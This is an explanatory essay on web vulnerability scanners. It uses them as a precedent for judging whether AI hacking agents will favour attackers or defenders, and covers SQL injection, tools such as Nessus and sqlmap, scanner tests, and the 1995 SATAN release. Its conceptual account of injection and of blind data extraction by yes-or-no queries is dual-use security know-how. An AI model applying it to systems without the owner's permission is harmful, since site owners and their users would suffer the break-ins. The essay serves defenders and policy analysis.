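# Web vulnerability scanners as a precedent for the spread of AI hacking agents

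## Injection flaws, scanners and what "adopted faster" can mean

A web vulnerability scanner is a program that sends test requests to a website and reports signs of security flaws. Scanners have circulated since the 1990s, and related tools also exploit the flaws they find. These programs work the same way for an owner who wants to repair a site and an intruder who wants to break into it. More recently, developers have built agents from language models, the technology behind chatbots, that can also find and exploit flaws. These agents reopen the old question of whether defenders or attackers adopt such tools faster, and who gains as a result. Nearly three decades of experience with scanners bear on this question, but that experience must be interpreted carefully because "faster" can mean at least four things, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same events.

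### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects more than a dozen official definitions, ranging from an error in computer software that causes unintended behaviour to "the inability to withstand adversity". Scanners look for vulnerabilities in the narrow sense. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability, and a flaw can exist for years before anyone writes an exploit for it.

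A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a problem. Once a flaw becomes public, usually together with a patch, security workers call it a known flaw or n-day. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Publishing a flaw tells owners what to repair, but Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) note in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* that it also usually raises the risk, because attackers become more likely to write exploits.

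Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's patch or disclosure to its first known use in an attack, and is negative if the attack came first. Time to patch is the time an organisation takes to fix its systems, counted from either the patch's release or the day the organisation detected the flaw, depending on the study. Figures with different starting points are not comparable.

### How SQL injection arises

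Most sites that hold accounts, orders or articles keep them in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. SQL injection is a flaw in which the database runs text typed by a visitor as part of such a command.

*Practical Identification of SQL Injection Vulnerabilities* (Dougherty, 2012) uses a login form as an example. The visitor types a name and password, and the site's program queries the database for a user with both. If the database returns one, the site lets the visitor in. A carelessly written program builds the query by inserting whatever the visitor typed into fixed text, with quotation marks to show where the typed part begins and ends. If the visitor types a quotation mark, it closes the quoted part early, and the database reads the rest as instructions. A visitor can use this to add a condition that is always true, so the query returns a user whatever the password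 and the site lets the visitor in.

Login forms are the simplest case. Any text that passes from a visitor to the database can carry an injection, including cookies, the small files a site stores in the visitor's browser. An intruder may read, alter or delete the whole database. Dougherty points out that even a site with no secrets is worth attacking, because the intruder can plant malicious code in its pages and infect visitors' computers.

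The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the developer writes the complete command first, with placeholders for the visitor's values, and the program sends those values to the database separately. According to the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, the database will then always distinguish code from data, whatever the visitor types. The program therefore does not have to detect hostile input. In the login example, the database would search for an account whose password exactly matches the odd text, including the quotation mark, and would find none.

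This is why parameters work better than cleaning the input by stripping or neutralising dangerous characters. Cleaning succeeds only if the developer has anticipated every dangerous form of input. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes such techniques as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often open to bypass. Parameters cannot stand in for a table name, a column name or a sort direction, so OWASP recommends that the program choose these from a fixed list of permitted values. Parameters also protect only the queries that use them, so one query built by pasting in user input is enough to leave a large application vulnerable.

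Horner and Hyslip's *SQL Injection* cites a December 1998 article in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. When they wrote, the flaw had been public knowledge for more than seventeen years and had relatively simple countermeasures. MySQL, a widely used database, introduced prepared statements, the mechanism behind parameterised queries, in 2004. In 2024, CISA and the FBI issued their alert because attackers had used SQL injection in a file-transfer product to compromise its users, affecting thousands of organisations.

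Rankings differ on how common SQL injection remains. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, ranked it second, up one place, in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) moved the wider category of injection down from third to fifth, and describes SQL injection as low in frequency but high in impact. The security firm NVISO remarks in *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) that developers who use modern frameworks, the ready-made foundations of most new applications, almost have to make an extra effort to introduce the flaw. It is probably now rare in new code but still present in older or hand-built code, whose owners are also the least likely to look for it.

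### Scanners, exploitation tools and agents

A scanner tests systems and lists possible flaws. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* describes the common type, which identifies the software on a machine and matches it against a database of known vulnerabilities. Nessus, one of the best-known scanners, relies on small test programs called plugins, which staff at its maker, Tenable, write as new flaws become public, according to the company's *Plugins*. NIST warns of high rates of false alarms and advises having an expert interpret the results.

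An exploitation tool also makes use of the flaws it finds. Metasploit is a collection of modules, and Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework* defines an exploit module as one that runs a sequence of commands against a specific vulnerability to provide access to the target. Another tool, sqlmap, detects SQL injection and can then extract the contents of the database. Such tools are used lawfully in penetration tests, which are attacks on a system, made with its owner's permission, to find flaws and confirm that they are real. CISA's *sqlmap* page lists the program among resources for defenders but warns that it may be used maliciously. Dougherty taught it to administrators in 2012 and mentioned evidence that attackers had already used it in successful break-ins. The line between scanning and exploiting is thin for SQL injection, because in Dougherty's judgement identifying such a flaw amounts to exploiting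 it.

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop in which it calls a tool, reads the output and chooses its next step. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, a memory and a goal. A scanner runs tests that its programmers wrote beforehand, whereas an agent decides the order of its steps as it goes and may call a scanner or sqlmap as one of its tools. Some agents run on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and use without the developer's oversight. Others use a model that a company runs on its own servers, where the company can monitor use and cut off access.

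### Four meanings of "adopted faster"

Adoption here means that a group regularly uses a tool, not just that the tool is available to it. Tenable's *The Growth of Vulnerability Assessment* dates the first announcement of Nessus to 4 April 1998, on the Bugtraq mailing list. Defenders and attackers could both get it from that day, but we can't tell from the date who went on to use it.

"Faster" can mean an earlier date of first use. This date is harder to establish for attackers than for defenders, because a company may announce that it has bought a scanner, while an attacker has every reason to keep quiet. Attackers' first use becomes public when somebody investigates a break-in and recognises the tool. Dougherty's remark about sqlmap, for instance, shows that attackers had it by 2012 at the latest, but they may have had it well before. The date of first use is also a poor measure of scale,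 since one person trying a tool is enough to set the date for all attackers or all defenders.

Adoption can also be measured as the share of each side that uses the tool, but this is hard to calculate because the size of each side is unclear. The defenders might be all website owners or all organisations with security staff, and the second group is far smaller and far more likely to own a scanner. Nobody has a register of attackers. Download figures do not help much, because attackers and defenders download the same file, and some people who download it never run it. Tenable's description of Nessus as the most widely adopted vulnerability assessment tool in the world compares it with rival products, and does not show what fraction of site owners use any scanner.

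Coverage is the share of all sites that each side tests. It counts sites rather than people, and counts each site once, however often someone tests it. OWASP made a similar choice for its 2025 list, which draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications. It counted an application with four instances of a weakness the same as one with 4,000, because automated tools list every instance separately while human testers tend to list a weakness once, and raw totals would therefore hide how many applications have the problem. Raw totals of scans would mislead in the same way, since a bank that scans its site every night would add 365 scans a year to the total but only one site to coverage.

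The last measure is the number of flaws that defenders fix before attackers reach them. It comes closest to what people care about, but scanning is only the first step. An owner can adopt a scanner early, run it regularly and still be attacked before a flaw is fixed. Souppaya and Scarfone list reasons why a repair may wait: the vendor has not finished the patch or has abandoned the product, or the organisation must test the change first or hold it for a scheduled outage. If the flaw is in the site's own code, there may be no vendor to supply a patch, and someone has to rewrite the query.

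### A thousand sites

Suppose 1,000 websites each have a different owner. Two hundred of the owners scan their own sites, and one attacker scans all 1,000.

The defenders are ahead by number of users, 200 to one, but behind by coverage. They have scanned 20 per cent of the sites and the attacker has scanned all of them, so only the attacker has tested the other 800. Which side has the larger share of its members using scanners depends on how many attackers there are. If there is only one, all attackers use scanners and a fifth of defenders do. If there are nineteen others who never scan anything, the attackers' share drops to 5 per cent and the defenders lead again, although the 800 sites are just as exposed.

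The imbalance comes from permission. Dougherty tells administrators never to run such tests without the explicit consent of the people responsible for the target. An owner who follows that rule tests one site, or a handful. Attackers do not ask for consent, so one attacker can test many sites. CISA's *Intro to VUL*, a guide to managing known vulnerabilities, describes attackers as continuously scanning for systems that may lack a patch and for which a public exploit exists. If another 100 owners in the example start scanning, the number of sites that only the attacker has tested falls from 800 to 700. A second attacker who works through the same list doubles the number of attackers using scanners but adds no newly tested site.

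Repairs can be put into the same picture. Let 100 of the 1,000 sites have an injection flaw, spread evenly, so that 20 flaws lie on sites whose owners scan and 80 on the rest. Assume generously that a scan always finds the flaw, and that owners who do not scan fix nothing. If the scanning owners repair half of theirs before the attacker arrives, 90 flaws remain for the attacker to find. If they repair every one, 80 remain. In general, with *V* flaws, a share *s* of sites scanned by their owners and a share *f* of the detected flaws repaired in time, the number left is

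*V* × (1 − *s* × *f*).

Because *s* and *f* multiply, a low value of either limits the total reduction in flaws. With *s* at 0.2, even perfect repair removes only a fifth of the flaws. With *f* at 0.5, every owner would have to scan to halve the number of open flaws. Assuming that flaws are evenly spread probably overstates the benefit of scanning, since owners who scan are likely to be more careful in other ways too, and neglected sites would then have more than their share of flaws.

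The example can also mislead in the other direction, because an owner who never scans may still be safe if the site updates itself or its framework uses parameterised queries by default. A single change to a popular framework could remove flaws from hundreds of the 1,000 sites without increasing the number of defenders who use scanners. If a hosting company scanned all 1,000 sites for its customers, attackers and defenders would each have one user and equal coverage. Not every attacker scans every site, either. Checking many sites for one known flaw is quick, but probing each site's custom code takes longer, so the assumption that the attacker covers 100 per cent of sites fits known flaws better than unknown ones.

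A count of users doesn't show how many sites each user tests, which sites those are, or whether anyone fixes the flaws the tests find. In the example, with 200 defenders and one attacker, there could be 90 open flaws, 80, or none if the framework has already eliminated them.

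## What scanners and sqlmap automate, and what they miss

In the thousand-site example, a scan always found the flaw. Real scanners miss many flaws and report others that do not exist. Nessus, web application scanners and sqlmap work quite differently, so they miss different flaws.

### Nessus: checking machines against a list

SC Media's *Vulnerability scanners* says early network scanners looked for active machines on a network, then for services listening on those machines, and finally for vulnerabilities. Nessus works in a similar way. It sends short messages to a range of addresses to find machines that answer. On each of these machines, it tries the ports, the numbered entry points through which programs accept connections, and identifies the program behind each open port. Many programs send their own name and version. Nessus then runs the plugins that match what it has found, each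 of which checks for one known flaw, and reports the results.

Without logging in to a machine, a scanner can usually identify the operating system, the open ports, the services on them and any details those services leak, according to *Better Internal Vulnerability Scanning With Authentication*. If the owner gives the scanner an account, it can read the list of installed software directly. Tenable's *The value of credentialed vulnerability scanning* describes this as far more accurate than a remote check, and safer. A scan with an account also finds flaws in programs that a remote check can't detect because they offer no service to the network.

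A scanner of this kind can only find flaws that somebody has written a check for. Google released a scanner called Tsunami in June 2020, and *A Performance Assessment of Free-to-Use Vulnerability Scanners* compared it with Nessus, OpenVAS and Nexpose. Tsunami was the fastest and used the least computing power, but it detected almost nothing because hardly any plugins existed for it yet.

### Web application scanners: crawl, attack, compare

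Lists of known flaws don't cover a site's custom code, so a web application scanner has to find flaws there by experiment. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) divides such a scanner into three modules. The crawler starts from a given address, follows links and records every place where the site accepts input, such as a form field or a file upload. The attack module sends values likely to trigger a flaw to each of these inputs. The analysis module then examines the pages that come back.

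The plainest sign of a SQL injection flaw is a database error message in the returned page. Some sites hide their errors, so scanners also send a command that would make the database pause if it were run, and check whether the page arrives late. To test for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an intruder plant code that runs in other visitors' browsers, some scanners first send random text containing special characters. They try the full range of attacks only if the site returns those characters unchanged.

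The crawler is the most important part of a scanner. Doupé and colleagues point out that a scanner with a weak attack module might miss a flaw, but a scanner will certainly miss a flaw on any page its crawler doesn't reach.

### sqlmap: from one field to the whole database

sqlmap does a narrower job in more depth. The user points it at a page, or gives it a list of addresses that a crawler has collected, and it tests whether any input there is injectable. Dougherty describes three methods. Two are the error messages and timed pauses that web scanners also use. In the third, sqlmap adds a condition to the query, once in a form that is true and once in a form that is false, and compares the two pages. If they differ in the expected way, the database has evaluated the condition. In Dougherty's three demonstrations, on deliberately vulnerable applications, sqlmap needed 30, 39 and 106 requests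 to confirm a flaw.

Next, sqlmap identifies the database product, because different products accept different commands. It can then extract the data and, on some systems, read the server's files or run commands on its operating system.

Extraction is easy if the site displays query results on the page, since one request can then return many values. Often the site displays nothing of the kind, and the intruder learns only whether a condition was true. Each request then answers one yes-or-no question. Suppose each character comes from a set of 128. The first question is whether the character lies in the upper half of the set, which leaves 64 candidates, and each further question halves the number again. Since 128 is 2⁷, seven questions settle one character. For *N* values of *L* characters each, drawn from a set of *K*, the number of requests is

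*N* × *L* × log₂ *K*,

with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number. The table compares a person who takes ten seconds over each request with a program that sends ten requests a second.

| Data extracted | Requests | By hand | By program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character | 7 | 70 seconds | under 1 second |
| One value of 20 characters | 140 | 23 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 10,000 such values | 1.4 million | 162 days without a break | 39 hours |

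The speeds are only illustrative, since timed pauses would slow the program down and sending several requests at once would speed it up. A patient person could extract one password this way by hand, but automation made it practical to steal a customer database.

Sqlmap's data extraction is much less useful to a site's owner than to an attacker. A few dozen requests are enough to show that a field is injectable, and the fix is the same whether or not anyone has copied the data. A penetration tester may extract a few records to convince a doubtful client, but only someone who wants the data itself needs the other 1.4 million requests.

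### How scanners have performed in tests

Network Computing's *VA Scanners Pinpoint Your Weak Spots* (2003) tested 11 network products and found shortcomings in all of them. The products with the best management and reporting features were weak at detecting flaws, while Nessus and two others reported a much higher percentage of the flaws but had weak management features.

In 2010, two academic groups published studies of web scanners. Bau, Bursztein and colleagues wrote *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing*, and Doupé and colleagues built a working photo-sharing site with 16 flaws and ran 11 scanners against it. The scanners ranged in price from free to tens of thousands of dollars, and each had three attempts. In the first, the scanner received only the site's front page. In the second, it also received a username and password. In the third, a person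 first browsed to every vulnerable page so that the scanner could find them.

No scanner found more than six of the site's 16 flaws, and eight went undetected by every scanner, even with a person guiding the scans. A group of students with average security skills found all but one. The test covered a single site that its makers had deliberately made hard to crawl, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

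Whether the scanners found the site's two SQL injection flaws depended on where each flaw lay. One was in the username field of the login form, and all 11 scanners found it in at least one of their attempts. The other involved the first name a visitor gives when registering. The site stored the name safely but later pasted it into a query on a different page. To find this flaw, a scanner had to create an account, log in, visit the second page and connect what happened there to the name it had entered earlier. Five scanners created accounts, but none found the flaw.

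In *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011) tested seven network scanners on 28 machines, with and without login details. They judged scanning usable when the scanner had login details, and more accurate on Windows than on Linux, but found that manual work was still needed to find every flaw. The later test that included Tsunami scored each tool by its correct findings as a share of all correct, false and missed ones, and no tool scored above 50 per cent. Even these scores are probably too high, because the test counted a flaw as missed only if another tool had reported it.

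The most worrying results come from scanners that certify online shops. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a shop with 29 flaws that a remote scan could in principle detect, and ordered scans from six commercial services that check shops against the card industry's security rules. The best service found 21 flaws and the worst found seven. All six missed both SQL injection flaws, which were in the customer and administrator login forms, and all six certified the shop while serious flaws remained. The researchers then tried four general web scanners on the flaws the services had missed, and only the open-source ZAP found either of the injection flaws. The paper does not name the certification services because some vendors forbid customers to publish test results, which also makes it hard for shop owners to find out which services are good.

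Two tests from 2026 suggest that scanners have become good at finding standard flaws on simple pages but still struggle with complicated sites. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran Burp Suite, a commercial web testing tool, on 200 cases, of which 87 were vulnerable. It flagged 91 cases, 70 of them correctly, which means it found about 80 per cent of the flaws. But the cases came from two applications made for teaching security, and Doupé's group had rejected one of them, WebGoat, in 2010 because it wasn't designed as a realistic test of scanners.

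*SpiderSapien* (Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) instead used nine real open-source applications to compare its own new scanner with six others at finding cross-site scripting. The new scanner found flaws in seven applications, and none of the others found any in more than two. The six older scanners together found 29 flaws, against 32 for the new one, but all 29 were in three applications. Doupé is a co-author, and the diagnosis that scanners fail to reach much of the site has changed little in 16 years.

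### Logins, multi-step pages and business logic

Part of the difficulty is logging in and staying logged in. In one of Dougherty's demonstrations, sqlmap would have missed a flaw without the cookie that identified a logged-in visitor. A web scanner may also log itself out by accident and keep testing the public pages without detecting the change. In *Enemy of the State*, Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues (2012) tried to solve this by having the scanner keep track of the site's state, such as who is logged in or what is in the shopping cart. These problems account for much of the poor performance. JARVIS, an add-on by Esposito, Rennhard and colleagues that improves crawling and logged-in scanning, more than doubled the detection performance of five free scanners.

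Modern pages add obstacles that a human visitor would hardly notice. Olsson and colleagues describe a project-management site where the visitor clicks a button to open a form. In the page's code the button is an ordinary label styled to look like a button, so many scanners ignore it. A scanner that does open the form may then click on something behind it, which closes the form. If the scanner fills in the form, the site may reject the entry because one field accepts only numbers, a rule that appears nowhere in the page's code.

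Flaws in business logic are even harder for scanners to find, because the site behaves exactly as it was programmed to. On Doupé's photo site, a customer could apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until the order cost nothing. This causes no error message or delay, so a tester has to know how coupons are supposed to work to recognise the flaw.

Access rules raise the same problem. If a visitor changes a number in an address and sees someone else's profile, the page looks normal, and only the site's owner knows whether that profile was meant to be public. According to *BACFuzz* (2025), neither ZAP nor Burp Suite supports testing which users may see an individual record. *Anota* (2025) reports that ZAP's access checks missed several flaws because they could not distinguish permission to read from permission to write.

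Conventional scanners can miss even ordinary injection flaws. *AWE* (2026), which proposes language-model agents as an alternative, points out that these scanners replay prepared inputs and can't invent new ones when a site filters its input in an unusual way. It rates sqlmap as excellent for SQL injection but of little use for anything else.

### False alarms and the work of reading a report

The number of false alarms varies widely between scanners. On Doupé's site, one scanner raised none in any of its attempts, though it found only three of the 16 flaws. Another, WebInspect, raised between 215 and 317 per attempt. Most of the false alarms across all the scanners were reports that the site was leaking the location of files on its server. In some cases the scanner had entered a file name into the guestbook, found it on the page afterwards and reported a leak.

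Someone has to separate a scanner's false findings from the real flaws. *A Quantitative Examination of the Current State of Corporate Security Practices* (Gibler, 2015) found that between 49 and 89 per cent of scan findings were false, depending on the industry. To find 100 real flaws, a company would have to check about 200 findings at the lower rate and about 900 at the higher one. Only 21 of Burp Suite's 91 findings were false in Sun's test, but that test used a teaching application, and a company's own systems are messier.

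Automatically filtering out false alarms tends to remove real flaws too. Sun and colleagues used a language model to review Burp Suite's findings, and their best version removed 10 of the 21 false alarms but also 16 of the 70 correct findings. This is partly because Burp Suite had grouped its 91 findings into about 30 alerts. A single alert could contain both real and false findings, so dismissing the whole alert would discard the real ones too.

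Setting up a scan also takes skill. *Anota*'s evaluation found that configuring ZAP's detection rules correctly required in-depth knowledge of the tool. Doupé and colleagues concluded that users of web scanners need to understand both the site and the scanner's limits, although vendors often sold the scanners as "point-and-click" products.

### Coverage for the defender, one hit for the attacker

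Missed flaws generally hurt the defender more than the attacker. Suppose a site has five flaws, any of which would let an intruder in, and a scanner has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each. The owner needs to find all five, and the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. An attacker needs only one, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9 per cent. If the scanner finds each flaw half the time, the chances are about 3 per cent for the owner and 97 per cent for the attacker.

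This calculation treats the two scans as independent, but they are not if both sides use the same program, because the same scanner with the same settings will mostly find the same flaws. An owner who scans first and repairs every flaw in the report therefore leaves little for an attacker with the same tool to find, even if the tool misses many others. The missed flaws become dangerous when the attacker has a better scanner or newer checks, or searches by hand, as Doupé's students did.

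Imperfect detection can be added to the earlier formula for the thousand sites. If *d* is the share of flaws that a scan detects, the number left open is

*V* × (1 − *s* × *d* × *f*).

If there are 100 flaws across a group of sites, owners scan a fifth of the sites, the scanner detects 80 per cent of the flaws there, and owners repair half of those in time, 92 flaws stay open. Perfect detection would leave 90. An attacker with the same scanner would find 72 of the 92 open flaws. Missing the other 20 matters little to an attacker who can move on to the next site, but an owner with one of those flaws may have a clean report and no reason to look further.

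False alarms are also a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. An attacker can test a finding by trying to exploit it, and drop it if nothing happens. A defender who drops a finding too early may leave a real flaw open. Defenders also have to persuade a developer that each finding is worth fixing.

Defenders also have to avoid damaging their own systems when they test them. Dougherty warns that sqlmap and ZAP can damage an application and advises running them only on a test copy, which a small business may not have. Rahaman and colleagues note that the card industry's scanners work on live shops, where the heavy probing that injection tests need could disrupt business. An attacker's only reason to hold back is to avoid being noticed.

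Logins, however, favor the defender. A company can get a more accurate scan by giving its scanner an account on every machine it owns, while an outsider usually has to scan over the network without logging in. The advantage shrinks on websites where anyone can register, and it disappears if the attacker has stolen a password.

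## How the tools were released to both sides at once

Owners gain most from a scanner if they use it before attackers do, so it matters which side gets a new one first and how much warning owners have. People argued about this most publicly in April 1995, when Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema put a network scanner called SATAN on the internet for anyone to download.

### What SATAN did and why its authors gave it away

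SATAN stood for Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. Farmer had already written COPS, a free program that checks the security of the computer it runs on, and had worked for the CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded US team that helps sites deal with break-ins. Venema, of Eindhoven University of Technology, had written TCP Wrapper, which controls and records network connections. Their 1993 paper, "Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It", mentioned their plan for a scanner. In *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), Farmer recalled that they had never dreamed people would care.

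SATAN's user chose a machine or a whole domain in a web browser, and the program looked for about ten well-known problems, including file systems shared with any computer, password files that outsiders could fetch, and old versions of the mail program sendmail. For each problem it found, it gave a tutorial on the flaw and how to fix it. The design had four levels of probing, but its developers had not implemented the fourth, which would have broken into the machine, according to a message by Venema reproduced in *Summary: Satan-where to find it* (Dietz, 1995).

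Farmer and Venema gave their reasons for releasing SATAN in *What SATAN Is* (1995), a Usenet posting. Computers were becoming more dependent on the network and more open to attack through it. Security teams and handbooks had already described all the flaws on SATAN's list, and intruders had long exploited them. Intruders also had more intrusive tools than SATAN, as did Farmer and Venema, who did not intend to give theirs away. They called SATAN "a two-edged sword". *Call Me Irresponsible* (Erickson, 1995), an editorial in the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, quotes Farmer as saying, "Unfortunately this is going to cause some serious damage to some people." Farmer still thought the release was justified because it would make administrators more diligent.

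Venema later told the Dutch magazine Computable that the main aim was to raise awareness. Unix users treated security flaws as taboo until 1988, when a self-spreading program known as the Internet worm disabled much of the network. Even in the early 1990s, Venema said, people frowned on looking for problems on a network.

The flaws were already public, but releasing SATAN could still do harm. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, pointed out that the information had been hard to find and collate, and that in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look. SATAN made it available to anyone with a suitable computer. Venema himself told Computable that if someone gives away a program that automates a difficult break-in, getting in suddenly takes no effort. SATAN automated only the search for a way in, but that search could be much of the work for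 an intruder with hundreds of machines to choose from.

### Rifles, rocket launchers and a lost job

The press and some security experts compared SATAN's release to handing out weapons, according to *Quotes about SATAN*, a page of the tool's documentation. The *Oakland Tribune* wrote of mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses. Mike Higgins, who led the US Defense Department's computer security team, spoke of "handing a gun to a 12-year-old". Donn Parker, a consultant at the research institute SRI, spoke of distributing rocket launchers through libraries and schools.

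These comparisons left out how SATAN could help potential victims. An administrator could use it to get the same list of weaknesses as an intruder, along with instructions for fixing them, whereas a rifle doesn't help the person it is aimed at. But this helped only administrators who had the time and equipment to run it. SATAN needed a powerful Unix workstation, and many small sites had nobody whose job was security.

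The page also had a quotation from *The New York Times* that SATAN "discovers vulnerabilities for which we have no solutions". This was partly right, since in *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995), the US Energy Department's computer security team judged most of the flaws easy to address but found that some had no satisfactory solution yet. One was in NFS, a service for sharing files across a network, which checked identity so weakly that a user's program could forge requests. Fisher's best advice was to find a version of NFS with encryption.

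Farmer had recently become head of security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. Shortly before the release, a vice president and some lawyers told Farmer to give SATAN only to the company's customers, turn it into a company product, abandon the release, or leave. Farmer left. The Los Angeles Times' *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired* reported that the company had been under considerable pressure to discipline Farmer. *Dangers of SATAN*, another page of the documentation, says opponents also ran a letter-writing campaign to stop the release. Neither effort delayed it. Venema was still in Eindhoven, where a server was the program's official site, and Dietz listed seven other download sites, including one at NASA.

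### Early copies, official and stolen

Some defenders received SATAN before its public release on 5 April. Farmer and Venema gave a first test version to selected experts on 24 February, 40 days before the release, and a second to selected major sites on 15 March. They also published the documentation on 15 March, which gave everyone 21 days to read about what SATAN would look for.

Some intruders also had a version of SATAN before its release. Kevin Mitnick, then a fugitive from the FBI, broke into Farmer's computer on 10 February, two weeks before the experts received their copies. The session summary in Takedown's *Kevin On Demand!* describes Mitnick searching files and mail for information about security holes and the FBI, and Erickson reports that he also took an early version of SATAN. On 9 March Christopher Klaus, who had written an earlier scanner called ISS, told a Usenet forum that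 old versions of SATAN had been circulating in the computer underground for some time.

The CERT Coordination Center had examined a test version of SATAN and warned everyone else before its release. Its advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), came out on 3 April. It listed each flaw SATAN looked for, pointed to the relevant fixes, and recommended free tools, including COPS and ISS, that administrators could run in the meantime. CERT accepted that the flaws were old, but thought an easy and widely available way to find them raised the threat to sites that had not fixed them. It also expected people to modify SATAN, perhaps by adding code that broke into systems.

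Administrators at the University of Pennsylvania planned to scan the campus network first thing on release day to get ahead of intruders, The Daily Pennsylvanian reported. Dan Updegrove, who helped run the university's computing services, welcomed an economical way of keeping up with hackers, who "may have nothing else to do", while administrators "have other lives". The university's security officer warned that the university might treat any unauthorised scan as an attempted break-in. Fisher said the safety of any system depended on who used SATAN on it first. Fisher's team had written Courtney, a program that reported computers making SATAN-like scans.

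Defenders who ran SATAN took on some risk. The program could follow connections from the chosen machine to others that trusted it, and so scan networks whose owners had not agreed to it. A setting limited how many steps it could take, but if every machine led to ten new ones, a limit of two steps would still let SATAN probe 110 machines besides the original target. SATAN's results would also help an intruder, so CERT told administrators to stop other users from reading them. On 21 April it published a revised warning, *SATAN Vulnerability* (1995), about a flaw in SATAN that could disclose a password. CERT Coordination Center (1995) also passed on an unverified report that someone had planted hostile code in a Linux copy of the program.

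### Did the attacks come?

Two days after the release, Klaus announced on the Bugtraq mailing list that the internet had survived the "hordes of hackers armed with SATAN". Klaus thought SATAN was a poor tool for intruders because it needed 32 megabytes of memory, more than many computers had, and depended on other software that an intruder might have to install first. Bicknell (1995), in *Re: SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, agreed that the press had exaggerated but rejected these reasons. Computer science students at Bicknell's university already had accounts on machines that could run SATAN and had the other software. Bicknell was more worried that people would write new modules for SATAN and make them easy for unskilled users to add.

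Klaus replied on 9 April, in another message titled *Re: SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995), that a few sites would obviously be hit, but far fewer than the press had suggested. Klaus sold a competing scanner and so had some reason to play down SATAN's power, but also recommended that everyone use SATAN.

Two or four days of calm prove little, because an intruder might take weeks to pick a target from the results of a scan, and the victim might take longer to notice. The records for the rest of 1995 are more useful. Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, went through CERT's files on 4,299 incidents and found SATAN named in 21 and ISS in 93. One SATAN incident was first reported in September 1994, almost seven months before the release. That fits the stories of early copies but doesn't prove them, because an incident could last for months and the scan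 might have come late in it.

*CERT(sm) Coordination Center Statistics* lists 2,341 incidents in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, an increase of 3 per cent after one of 75 per cent the year before. Howard, who regrouped the incidents, found a slight fall. If SATAN had caused anything like the predicted disaster, it should have shown up in these figures. But CERT gave other reasons for the slowdown: newer response teams were taking some of the reports, sites were handling more incidents themselves, and its staff had become better at recognising when several reports belonged to one incident.

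These records also miss a great deal. CERT's staff did not systematically note the tools used, so 21 is a minimum. Many victims never reported an attack, or never knew of one. *Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998) cites two US military studies, one finding that one in eight attacks was reported and the other about one in 140. An administrator who kept good logs could easily spot a SATAN scan, but CERT had warned that many Unix programs did not record enough to reveal one.

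CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (July 1995) reported a large increase in attacks on NFS, many of them successful, and said that programs to automate them had become widespread. Three of SATAN's checks concerned NFS. But CERT did not mention SATAN and had published an advisory on these weaknesses the year before, so the increase may have been unrelated to SATAN.

The alarm may also have been partly responsible for the calm. Administrators had three weeks' notice of the flaws, a checklist from CERT and newspaper stories to show their managers. If many of them made repairs in that time, the quiet April would show that the warnings worked, and a similar tool released without publicity might have done more damage. But the repairs were far from complete. Bicknell had predicted that administrators would close the holes on almost every machine within a week, yet when Farmer surveyed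 the web servers of banks, newspapers, the US government and other organisations in late 1996, three quarters of the servers ran software with known flaws, according to Venema.

Venema, who co-wrote SATAN, told Computable that the feared wave of break-ins never came, and that response teams and police thought the tool had done more good than harm. The second claim is his account of other people's opinions, but the incident counts support the first. They rule out a catastrophe in 1995 fairly well, though they don't show whether SATAN led to somewhat more or somewhat fewer break-ins than there would otherwise have been.

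### ISS and the attempt to control a scanner

The Internet Security Scanner (ISS) had been free to download for about two years when SATAN appeared. Fisher considered the free version fairly weak, with few checks and no proper user interface. Klaus was puzzled by the "mass hysteria" over SATAN, since programs that could be abused in the same way had been on the internet for years. He suspected that the name was part of the reason.

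Klaus's main objection to SATAN was that its release was "control-free". By then he had turned ISS into a commercial product, partly so he could work on it full time and partly to avoid giving intruders new abilities with every check he added. Fear of a lawsuit was another reason, as people were already discussing whether someone would sue Farmer. The commercial version would scan only particular networks and machines. SATAN's users set its limits themselves in a configuration file, so the limits prevented accidents but could not stop an intruder.

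Klaus had not heard of any intruders using the commercial ISS 2.1. This is weak evidence that the restriction worked, since Klaus was the seller and might not have heard. Even if it did work, intruders could still get a scanner, because Klaus had left the free version on public servers. Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus announced an updated free version, ISS 1.3, and said it had many more checks than SATAN. Howard's count of 93 incidents does not distinguish between versions, but an intruder who wanted ISS did not need to steal the commercial one. Klaus could still control access to the newest checks.

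Such control also hurt defenders. Silicon Graphics' offer to release SATAN to its customers would have kept the program from many intruders, at least until someone leaked it, but also from every other company's customers. Charging for a tool similarly keeps it from owners who cannot pay.

### Nessus: free software, then closed source

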